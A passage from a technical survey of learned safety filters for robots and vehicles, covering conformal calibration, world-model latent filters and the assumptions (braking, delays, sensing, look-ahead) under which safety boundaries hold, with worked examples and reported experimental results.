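A filter that never returns control avoids this mismatch. *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2020) tests such a filter on a simulated robot that moves through buildings using a camera. From each image, a network estimates the probability that the robot can no longer stop safely. If the estimate reaches a threshold, the robot brakes and the run ends. Until then, the run is identical to one without a filter, so the designer can collect one set of calibration data without the filter and try every threshold on it.

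The failure rate is at most the measured rate at which unfiltered runs become unsafe, multiplied by the measured rate at which the network misses the moment when they do. In this test the task policy was unsafe in about 70% of runs, and the designers would accept a failure rate of 10%, so the network had to recognise at least 6/7 of the dangerous moments, or about 86%. Park and colleagues used cautious estimates of both rates, so that the limit would hold with 99% confidence, and chose the threshold that stopped the robot least often.

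The calibrated filter met its target on new runs, but a filter with a threshold of 0.5 did not. The robot reached its goal less often with the calibrated filter, as expected with such an unsafe task policy.

### Adjusting the threshold during use

*Adaptive conformal inference* keeps adjusting the threshold while the system runs. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, April 2026) uses it to correct a learned safety value. After each action, the filter compares the value it predicted with an updated value based on the next camera image. It counts an error if the prediction exceeded the updated value by more than the current correction.

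The filter chooses the correction from its past scores, as in ordinary conformal prediction, but the accepted error rate now changes at each step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errorₜ).

The target α and the learning rate λ are fixed, and errorₜ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, an error lowers the accepted rate by 0.04, which usually makes the correction larger. A step without an error raises the rate by 0.01. Four steps without an error therefore cancel one error, and the long-run share of errors settles at 20%. If the accepted rate starts at 0.2, the share over 1,000 steps is within 1.7 percentage points of that figure.

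This holds for any sequence of states, even if the environment changes, because the rule reacts to errors as they occur. But it limits only the average number of errors, and those errors could all occur at the most dangerous moments. The updated value also comes from the same network as the prediction. If the network misses an obstacle in both images, the two values agree and the filter records no error.

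The main test used a simulated car that steers toward goals among obstacles. Each controller drove 25 runs of 1,000 steps. In the table, a violation is a step on which the learned safety value is too low.

| Filter | Violations per run | Steps under the backup policy | Goals reached per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287.2 | – | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.4 | 44.0 | 415.8 | 1.32 |
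| Adaptive, α = 0.2 | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.1 | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

With the adaptive filter at α = 0.1, the agent had about one-seventh as many violations as with the fixed threshold and reached about 30% fewer goals, the largest loss at any setting. At two of the five settings, it reached slightly more goals than with the fixed threshold. The fixed threshold had already cut the number of goals by 80% compared with no filter, a far larger loss than the adaptive filter added.

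Huriot and colleagues do not report the number of collisions, so the sevenfold reduction applies to the network's estimate of danger. The advantage was smaller in a simpler driving task, where violations fell from 3.4 to 2.4 in runs of about 600 steps with random disturbances to both speed and steering.

### Boundaries inside a world model

The filter of Huriot and colleagues works from camera images rather than positions and speeds. It uses a *world model*, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and predicts how the list will change after an action. This section calls the list a *code*, though it is often called a latent. Codes let designers draw boundaries around failures that are hard to express as a distance, such as spilling the contents of a bag.

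Compression discards information, so a safe scene and an unsafe one may receive the same code. Suppose the code for the braking car records distance and speed but not ice. At 20 m/s, the car needs 40 m to stop on a dry road and 80 m on an icy one, so with 60 m left it can stop in time only if the road is dry. The filter receives the same code in both cases and has to make the same decision. If it lets the car coast, the car will crash when the road is icy, but if it brakes, it will do so unnecessarily whenever the road is dry.

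*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, October 2026) shows when an added safety margin can solve this problem. The margin has two parts. The first covers errors in predicting how the code moves and equals Lγ/κ, where L is the steepest slope of the barrier function, γ is the largest prediction error, and κ is the constant from the barrier condition. With a slope of 1, an error of 0.5 m/s and κ = 0.5 per second, this part is 1 m.

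The second part, which the paper calls the *fiber defect*, covers differences between states that share a code. A fiber is the set of all states with the same code. In the car example at 20 m/s, the safety value is 40 m lower on ice than on a dry road, so a filter that assumes a dry road needs an extra 40 m. It then starts full braking at 80 m, which is early enough on either surface. With a top speed of 30 m/s, the defect is at most 90 m. The designer still must check that the barrier condition holds at the new boundary.

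Some missing information can be recovered. For example, if the code contained only distance, we could calculate the speed from two successive codes. Other missing information has effects that fade or stay bounded, and a finite margin can cover those effects.

In the worst case, the missing quantity does not affect the codes, grows by itself, and makes the system less safe without limit. The paper constructs such a system with one visible and one hidden variable. With both multipliers set to 1, its safety margin is 1 minus the visible variable minus the hidden one. If the visible variable stays at 0 and the hidden one starts at 0, the margin stays at 1. If the hidden variable instead starts at 0.1 and doubles every second, the margin is 0.2 after three seconds and −0.6 after four. The codes and actions are identical in both runs, so no filter or alarm that uses only these can distinguish the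 runs, however much data it has. The world model also predicts every code perfectly, so its prediction error can't be used to detect the danger.

Similarly, in experiments with learned codes for a cart-pole, the estimated fiber defect indicated which codes allowed a useful safety bound, but the size of the prediction error did not.

### How many safe actions a filter has to refuse

Calculating the fiber defect requires the true state, which a robot with a camera usually doesn't have. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) offers a measure that needs only recorded actions labelled safe or unsafe. Two images almost never produce exactly the same code, so the method groups similar codes and similar actions into cells. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one.

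Suppose 100 safe actions fall into three cells. The first cell has 60 safe actions and no unsafe ones, the second has 30 safe and 5 unsafe, and the third has 10 safe and 45 unsafe. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded unsafe action must refuse the second and third cells. It therefore refuses 40 of the 100 safe actions, an overlap of 40%. The general proof uses the same count. Such a filter must refuse every cell that contains a recorded unsafe action, so the share of safe actions it refuses is at least the overlap, and equals the overlap if it refuses only those cells.

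The minimum applies to filters that treat each cell as a unit. A classifier that takes the code itself as input can separate safe from unsafe actions within a cell if their codes differ.

The team tested three encoders, the networks that turn images into codes, in a simulated maze. A planner pushed a ball toward a goal, and a block was in a different place in each episode. The ball's position and speed were available as numbers, but the block appeared only in the camera images. An action was unsafe if the ball touched a wall or the block during five pushes or while braking afterwards.

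For each encoder, the team trained a classifier to give every action a danger score. They calibrated it on unsafe actions only, which directly limits the share of unsafe actions the filter accepts. They took one unsafe action from each of 598 episodes and set the threshold at the 11th lowest score. A new unsafe action from the same source then has at most an 11/599 (1.8%) chance of scoring below the threshold and being accepted, within the chosen limit of 2%.

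| Encoder | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions accepted | Unsafe actions accepted where the block was the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model trained without safety labels | 96–97% | 30.2% | 1.8% | 15.3% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 94–96% | 31.8% | 2.1% | 11.6% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 16.1% | 2.1% | 2.9% |

All three filters accepted about 2% of unsafe actions, as calibration is meant to ensure. But the filter that used the ordinary world model accepted 15.3% of the unsafe actions in which the block was the danger. Its overall rate stayed low because the data contained many walls.

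To check whether the codes recorded the block's position, the team made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in that position, which made the same action safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The ordinary world model gave both scenes in each pair almost identical codes. Its filter rejected the action in both scenes for 484 pairs and accepted it in both for the other 116. The filter with the separate encoder was correct on both scenes in 86% of the pairs. A world model learns to predict its own next code, and it can apparently do this well without recording where the block is.

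Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals, but about 48% of all episodes ended in contact with a wall or the block. With the filter on the separate encoder, it still reached 72%, and contacts fell to about 7% of episodes. The filters on the two world models allowed even fewer contacts, mostly because they kept stopping the ball, and the planner reached only 39% and 32% of the reachable goals.

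The overlap depends on the size of the cells. With twice as many code groups, it fell to 37% for the separate encoder and to about 85% for the ordinary world model, so overlaps are comparable only at the same resolution. The share of safe actions refused also depends on the classifier. One that received the block's exact position had all the information it needed, but it refused 25.9% of safe actions, more than the one with the separate encoder. The results come from one maze and one type of world model. The team also calibrated the filters on random actions, so the 2% limit doesn't formally cover the actions a planner proposes.

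### Defining failure with a picture

Most filters learn one fixed failure set. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user define failure at run time with an image of what should not happen. For example, a robot sweeping objects across a table might have to keep them out of one area today and another tomorrow.

An additional network converts the codes so that similar numbers mean similar situations. A situation then counts as a failure if it is too similar to the one in the user's image. Conformal prediction sets the similarity limit from pairs of images that people have labelled as similar. During training, the filter treats randomly chosen images as failures, so it learns safety values for many possible failure sets.

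The reported rates imply that, in a simulated driving task with 50 different failure images, the adaptable filter classified about 8% of unsafe states as safe, compared with about 4% for a filter trained for one fixed failure set. When the car started in a safe state, the adaptable filter's backup policy kept it safe 92.4% of the time, compared with 90.8% for the fixed filter's policy.

In one variant, Agrawal and colleagues encountered the shared-code problem because they gave the filter only the converted codes, which describe the car's position but not its heading. The share of safe runs fell to 50.4%.

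Agrawal and colleagues also tested the filter on a real robot arm that swept chocolates across a table under human control. In 30 recorded movements with different failure images, the chocolates came closer to the forbidden area than allowed less than 2% of the time. The method works only for failure images similar to those in the world model's training data. Its calibration covers the similarity measure but not the learned safety value. They apply the same threshold to the safety value, assuming its errors are small, so the conformal guarantee does not extend to the boundary the filter uses.

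### One filter for several robots

A filter usually must be retrained for each robot, because the same hand movement can swing one robot's elbow into an obstacle but not another's. In *CrossSafe*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) train one filter for several two-armed robots. The filter receives the position and motion of each arm segment and a 3D description of the scene. Its backup policy controls the joints directly, so it can move different robots in different ways.

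The team used five simulated robots and five tasks, such as stacking bowls, with a drink carton placed in the way. They trained the filter on four robots and tested it on all five, repeating this until each robot had been left out of training once.

| | Runs with a collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64.1% | 32.2% |
| Filter, robots used in its training | 39.8% | 23.7% |
| Filter, robot left out of its training | 49.8% | 29.4% |

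Some of what the filter learned therefore carries over to a new robot. It slightly reduced collisions, from 66.0% to 60.4%, on the only robot with seven joints per arm, even though all the training robots had six. On another robot, the Piper, collisions rose from 51.6% to 56.0%. The vision network that supplies the scene description may also have been trained earlier on data from the left-out robots.

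The remaining collision rates are far too high for the filter to serve as the only protection. One possible cause is the discount factor of 0.9, which can prevent the filter from detecting doomed states until shortly before failure, though the experiments do not test this. Speed would also be an obstacle on real hardware, because the simulated robots choose an action every 40 milliseconds and the filter needs 73 milliseconds for each decision. The team proposes conformal calibration as a next step, which could reliably quantify the filter's errors. However, the highway tests suggest that switching to the backup policy earlier will help only if that policy can handle the states in which it takes over.

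## Conditions under which a boundary can be trusted

Calibration measures how often a boundary is wrong under the conditions of the held-out trials, and a proof covers only the system that its model describes. Both may stop applying if it starts to rain. Every boundary depends on assumptions about the brakes, the timing, the sensors, other road users and the list of dangers. Real systems are often weaker and slower than their models and have less information, so a failed assumption usually causes false-safe errors.

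### Brakes weaker than the model

At 20 m/s, a wet road that halves the car's braking to 2.5 m/s² moves the best-possible boundary from 40 m to 80 m before the wall, just as ice does. A filter that still waits until 40 m to brake lets the car hit the wall at about 14 m/s. Assuming the road is wet when it is dry only makes the car brake too early.

Comparing predicted and measured motion can reveal a wrong model, but not always in time. The gentle task policy commands 2.5 m/s², which is still achievable on the wet road, so the car moves exactly as predicted until the filter commands full braking. By then it is too late. Detecting the problem earlier requires an occasional hard braking test or a sensor that measures the road's grip.

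If the model is learned, a designer can keep the system away from states where the model is unreliable. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* detects such states by measuring how much the predictions of several networks disagree. On the cart-pole, none of its ten training runs had more than one failure. The method protects the system only to the extent that the model is accurate where the networks agree. For example, if all of a car's training data came from dry roads and the state does not include wetness, the networks will agree on a stopping distance that is wrong for wet roads.

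A safety filter's solver can keep returning actions even when the filter's model is wrong. In one test in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, removing a constraint made the filter's model of the vehicle's response inaccurate. Across 12 track layouts, the lowest barrier value fell from +0.29 to −0.05, so the vehicle left the learned safe set. The solver still returned an action at every step, but it had to relax the barrier condition on 2.77% of steps, up from 0.16%. This increase was a better warning that the model was wrong.

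### Time steps and delays

The formula d ≥ v²/10 assumes that the filter monitors the car continuously and that the brakes respond at once. At 20 m/s, the car travels 2 m in a 0.1-second step. If the filter checks only once per step, the car may be just over 40 m from the wall at one check, so the task policy stays in control, and just over 38 m away at the next. Even under full braking from there, the car hits the wall at up to 4.5 m/s. If the brakes also take 0.3 seconds to respond, the car travels another 6 m before it starts to slow and hits the wall at about 9 m/s.

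Engineers can measure such delays by recording when a sensor reading arrives and when the brakes respond. The filter should then test the state the car will have reached when the brakes respond. For a car that coasts during a total delay of τ seconds, the boundary becomes d ≥ vτ + v²/10, which is 48 m at 20 m/s with a delay of 0.4 seconds. If the task policy can accelerate at 3 m/s² during the delay, the boundary is about 53 m.

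The size of this error differs widely between robots. Derajić runs filters for a delivery robot at least 200 times per second, so at 1 m/s the robot moves at most 5 mm between decisions. Cinun and Hu (SAFTER) run their filter for a four-legged robot ten times per second, and the robot can receive commands of up to 2 m/s, so it can move up to 20 cm between decisions, although the safety proof assumes continuous correction.

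Their filter adds a clearance of 24 cm around the robot's body, which is enough to cover this error alone. But its model also assumes that the robot can stop from 2 m/s within 25 cm, starting with a deceleration of 16 m/s². If the robot's feet could provide only 5 m/s², it would need 40 cm. The extra 15 cm would also fit within the clearance, but the two errors together would not. This is a worst case, since the filter normally slows the robot before it gets this close, but it shows why a designer should compare the margin with the sum of the errors it has to cover, not with each error alone.

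### Computing the boundary for the worst disturbance

The main protection against an uncertain model is the worst-case calculation used in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. It adds a minimum over an assumed range of disturbances w to the safety value equation:

V(x) = min{margin(x), max over actions of [min over w of V(next state)]}.

Rao and colleagues use the same order, in which an imagined opponent sees the controller's action before choosing the disturbance. A controller that can stay safe against this opponent can also handle gusts, worn brakes and people who react to it, as long as their effects stay within the assumed range.

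For the car, the worst disturbance is always the weakest braking in the range. The table shows the resulting boundary at 20 m/s. The last column assumes the road turns out to be wet and allows braking of only 2.5 m/s².

| Weakest braking assumed | Boundary | Safe distances refused on a dry road | Impact speed on a wet road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 40 m | none | 14 m/s |
| 4 m/s² | 50 m | 40–50 m | 12 m/s |
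| 3 m/s² | 67 m | 40–67 m | 8 m/s |
| 2.5 m/s² | 80 m | 40–80 m | no impact |
| 1 m/s² | 200 m | 40–200 m | no impact |

A boundary set for a wet road excludes some states that are safe when the road is dry. Among distances of up to 100 m, it excludes two thirds of the safe states at 20 m/s and about 15% of the safe states over all speeds up to 20 m/s. With a reliable road sensor, the filter could switch between the 40 m and 80 m boundaries and exclude fewer safe states, but safety would then depend on the sensor.

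Ganai and colleagues warn in their survey that planning for the worst case can be excessively conservative. In 2024, learned boundaries for large systems rarely accounted for worst-case disturbances. Among the methods the survey compares, those that considered an adversarial disturbance had published results for at most 10 state variables, while those that assumed no disturbance had reached 112. Rao and colleagues have since trained neural networks against adversarial disturbances in continuous control tasks, but a learned adversary may miss the worst disturbance, and the boundary would then treat some unsafe states as safe.

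A disturbance outside the assumed range voids the guarantee, but it does not always cause a failure. Suppose the designer assumes braking of at least 4 m/s², so full braking starts 50 m from the wall. The first 10 m of road are wet and allow only 2.5 m/s², and the rest is dry. The safety value d − v²/8 falls from 0 to −3.75 m on the wet patch. It then recovers because the dry road provides more braking than the designer assumed, and the car stops 5 m from the wall.

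While the backup controller is running, the exact worst-case safety value should never fall. If it does, some assumption has failed, and the system can raise an alarm or take stronger measures before any contact.

### Errors and gaps in observation

A filter can only use the state that its sensors report. Suppose the car's distance reading may be wrong by up to 1 m and its speed reading by up to 1 m/s. When the speed reading is 20 m/s, the true speed may be 21 m/s, at which the car needs 44.1 m to stop. The possible distance error adds another 1 m, so the filter has to start braking at a reading of 45.1 m, rather than the 40 m that would be enough if both readings were exact. Most of the extra 5.1 m comes from the speed error, because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed.

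Sensor readings can err in either direction, and comparing two independent sensors can reveal a fault in one of them. An obstacle outside the sensors' view is harder to handle because the calculation omits it. To allow for such obstacles, a car should drive slowly enough to stop within the visible distance. In fog that limits the view to 50 m, a car that updates its observation every 0.1 seconds should stay below about 22 m/s.

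Derajić applies this reasoning to a simulated robot that moves at a constant 1 m/s and cannot stop. It sees about 3 m in each direction and updates its view 20 times per second, so it travels 5 cm between updates. Its smallest turning radius is 2 m, which is also the distance it needs to turn parallel to a flat wall ahead, so it has almost a metre to spare. The robot needs more room in the inner corner between two shelves, and the spare metre may not be enough there. Derajić therefore treats the calculation as a plausibility check, not a guarantee for every building.

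For obstacles that the sensors do detect, Derajić limits the damage that a badly trained network can do. The network predicts a correction that can't be negative, and the filter subtracts it from the measured margin to get the safety value. For the car, this value is d minus the predicted stopping distance. However wrong the network is, the filter can never classify a detected obstacle's own position as safe. But if the network underestimates the correction, the filter can still miss doomed states.

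Like the codes for camera images, the state can also omit something that matters, such as ice, and accuracy in the other variables can't make up for the omission.

### People who move differently from the model

Derajić computes a worst-case boundary for one robot avoiding one pedestrian. The pedestrian can walk at up to 1.2 m/s and turn by up to 0.35 radians (about 20°) per second. The calculation allows any movement within these limits and assumes that the pedestrian never makes way for the robot. The unsafe region for an oncoming pedestrian therefore extends several metres ahead of the robot, although a collision is defined as coming within 0.8 m.

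At the limit of 20° per second, a quarter turn takes 4.5 seconds, but a real person can turn much faster. Faster turns cause false-safe errors. The designer can find these turns by comparing recorded movements with the limits and can then widen the limits, but each increase enlarges the region the robot has to avoid.

Several dangers can also make a state unsafe together even when each is avoidable on its own. Suppose the car is 45 m from the wall at 20 m/s, and a lorry that can brake at only 3 m/s² follows 5 m behind at the same speed. The car can brake at 5 m/s² and avoid the wall, but then the lorry hits it. Or it can brake at 3 m/s² and avoid the lorry, but then it needs 67 m to stop and hits the wall. Combining boundaries calculated separately for the wall and the lorry would therefore wrongly classify this state as safe.

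Derajić tested the pedestrian filter in 100 simulated scenarios for each crowd size. The robot could not stop completely, and the pedestrians did not avoid it. It reached its goal without a collision in about 95% of runs with 5 pedestrians, 92% with 10 and 82% with 15. The best competing method succeeded in 64% of runs with 15. Derajić suggests three causes for the remaining failures: sharp turns, pedestrians who together block every escape route, and pedestrians who come into view too late. The experiments don't show how much each contributed.

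### A look-ahead that ends too early

The look-ahead a filter needs depends on the brakes and the road. On a dry road, four seconds are enough for a car at 20 m/s because it stops within that time. On a wet road, the car has covered 60 m after four seconds of full braking and is still moving at 10 m/s. A filter with a four-second look-ahead therefore accepts every distance above 60 m, even if it uses the correct braking figure, while the true boundary is at 80 m. A designer who changes the braking figure in the model has to update the look-ahead as well.

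Derajić measured this effect on a simulated underwater vehicle with 12 state variables. The network's training labels came from a search that always extended 40 steps ahead. With steps of 0.02 seconds, the search covered only 0.8 seconds, less than the vehicle needs to brake. Of the states that the network classified as safe, 3.94% led to failure, compared with 1% in the main tests. With steps of 0.4 seconds, the search covered 16 seconds, but such coarse steps described the motion poorly, and the boundary became too conservative. Of the states that the network rejected, 7% were safe, compared with 2.3% in the main tests.

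A discount factor also limits the look-ahead, as So and colleagues point out.

One can check whether a look-ahead is long enough by doubling it and seeing whether any state changes from safe to unsafe. Accepting only manoeuvres that end in a permanently safe state, as the filters that simulate a backup controller do, gives stronger protection. A short look-ahead then makes the filter conservative instead of unsafe. In the wet-road example, a car travelling at 20 m/s has not stopped after four seconds, so the filter rejects every distance at that speed.

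This end condition can exclude spaces that the robot could fit into. In the filter of Cinun and Hu, the braking manoeuvre must end with all detected obstacles outside an ellipse that extends 1.19 m in front of and behind the robot and 0.99 m to each side. No position in a long passage less than about 2 m wide meets this condition, although the robot is only 31 cm wide.

### A danger missing from the failure set

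Suppose a person is standing 2 m in front of the wall, and the failure set contains only the wall. A car that brakes fully from 40 m stops just in time to avoid the wall, but it hits the person at about 4.5 m/s. The brakes, timing and calculation were all correct, but the boundary didn't account for the person because the failure set left them out.

Finding a danger that was left out of the definition of unsafe states takes a review by people who know how the system will operate, along with reports of accidents and near misses. The omission doesn't appear in the barrier value or in a comparison of predicted and measured motion. Hobbs and colleagues corrected an omission of this kind by adding a collision filter for their formation flight. A general speed limit also reduces the harm from dangers that nobody listed.

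Such gaps can be easy to miss in test results. Cinun and Hu count a fall as a failure, but their filter's conditions cover only obstacles and command limits. Their robot could therefore satisfy every condition and still lose its balance and fall.

### Negative barrier values on real robots

Derajić's dissertation (October 2026) gives a hardware example of a small violation. A delivery robot that did all its computing on board drove at constant speed through ten random arrangements of fixed obstacles. It completed all ten with the learned filter, which had been trained only on simulated warehouse data. The best planner without a filter completed seven. Ten successes out of ten are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence.

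The barrier value occasionally fell slightly below zero during these runs and again when the robot avoided pedestrians, whose positions and speeds it estimated with a laser scanner and stereo cameras. *CN-CBF* (2026), an earlier report on the pedestrian filter, attributes the negative values to measurement noise and differences between the robot and its model. The robot touched nobody because the filter treated the robot and the pedestrians as larger than they were, as in the VertexCBF trials of Derajić and colleagues.

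During those moments the robot was outside its estimated safe set, so the invariance proof no longer applied. Even ignoring the physical margin, a negative value still did not make a collision certain, because the pedestrian boundary assumes the most dangerous movement within the limits and the real pedestrians may have moved less dangerously. The formula that combines several pedestrians is also cautious. With the setting used in the tests, two equally close pedestrians give a combined value 17 cm lower than either one alone.

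A small quadrotor also avoided five moving drones while its barrier value briefly went negative. It collided in the same task when it used two other filters. One demanding scenario can't show how often any of the filters fails. Together, the hardware runs support adding a physical margin to a learned boundary, but they don't show how large that margin must be to cover rarer and larger errors.

### Unfamiliar obstacle layouts

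Cinun and Hu measured how often their four-legged robot failed as its surroundings became less like those used in training. They trained it in simulation on five maps, each 15 m square, with round obstacles of 0.6 m radius in varying arrangements. With the filter, it failed in 0.3% of episodes on these maps. They then tested it on three new layouts with fixed obstacles, for 500 episodes each.

The table compares three policies, all tested with the same filter. Cinun and Hu trained the standard policy, which also appears in the earlier comparison of filters, with a penalty for corrections, and they accounted for how the filter changes each action when calculating the policy's updates. They trained the second policy without the penalty. They trained the third with the penalty but calculated its updates as if the filter's correction step left every action unchanged. A failure is a collision,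 a fall or contact with the outer wall.

| New layout | Failures, standard policy | Failures, no correction penalty | Failures, filter's effect ignored in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| More obstacles, start and goal swapped | 1.2% | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| Narrower passages | 11.4% | 1.8% | 58.4% |
| New shapes and sizes, even less space | 38.6% | 20.6% | 93.8% |

If the filter's guarantee had covered everything that happened in these tests, no policy could have driven the robot into an obstacle. The only failures would have been falls, which are unlikely to explain such large differences between policies on their own. The results therefore suggest that the filter's assumptions failed more often in tight spaces, and that a well-trained policy avoided many of the situations in which they failed. The tests had no moving obstacles, but the assumptions may have failed because of the time between decisions,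 hidden obstacles, or the difference between commanded and actual motion.

The lead over the best competing method was three trials out of 30 on the first of the two real maps, which could be due to chance, and 18 out of 30 on the second, which is too large to be due to chance.

Derajić found a much smaller effect in a simulated quadrotor test. The filter was trained with round obstacles of 0.5 m radius. When the radius varied from 0.2 to 1 m, its success rate fell only from 91.5% to 90.5%, with 200 runs in each setting. The success rate of a filter with hand-tuned settings fell from 58.5% to 45%. This test changed only obstacle size, and the task controller was a fixed formula that didn't depend on training maps, so the two studies don't show which filter is more robust. Researchers who test a filter on new obstacles should therefore state what changed and which task policy the filter had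 to correct.

### Assumptions and remaining guarantees

The table lists the main assumptions behind each kind of boundary and what still holds when one of them fails. Any boundary specific to one task policy also stops being valid when training changes that policy.

| Kind of boundary | Assumptions it needs | What remains when one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Searched | The simulator matches the real system, and the search repeats actions often enough to see rare outcomes | A list of situations worth testing again, with no guarantee for any state |
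| Classified | The labels are correct, and new states resemble the labelled ones | The measured error rate for the old conditions, with no guarantee for the new ones |
| Learned value | The network is accurate near the boundary, its look-ahead is long enough, and the dynamics have not changed | No guarantee in general. If the network only subtracts from the measured margin, it still never classifies a detected obstacle's position as safe |
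| Verified region | The solver is correct, the region covers the real inputs, and the rule about forbidden actions prevents failure | If only the rule is wrong, the network still obeys it throughout the region, but obeying it may not prevent a failure |
| Barrier | The condition holds everywhere in the safe set, the controls are strong enough, the filter acts often enough, and disturbances stay within their limits | No proof of safety. A physical margin can still prevent contact if the error is smaller than the margin |
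| Finite shield | The model includes every possible outcome, and the shield knows the current state | If only the probabilities are wrong, a shield that allows no risk remains valid. If an outcome is missing, no guarantee remains |
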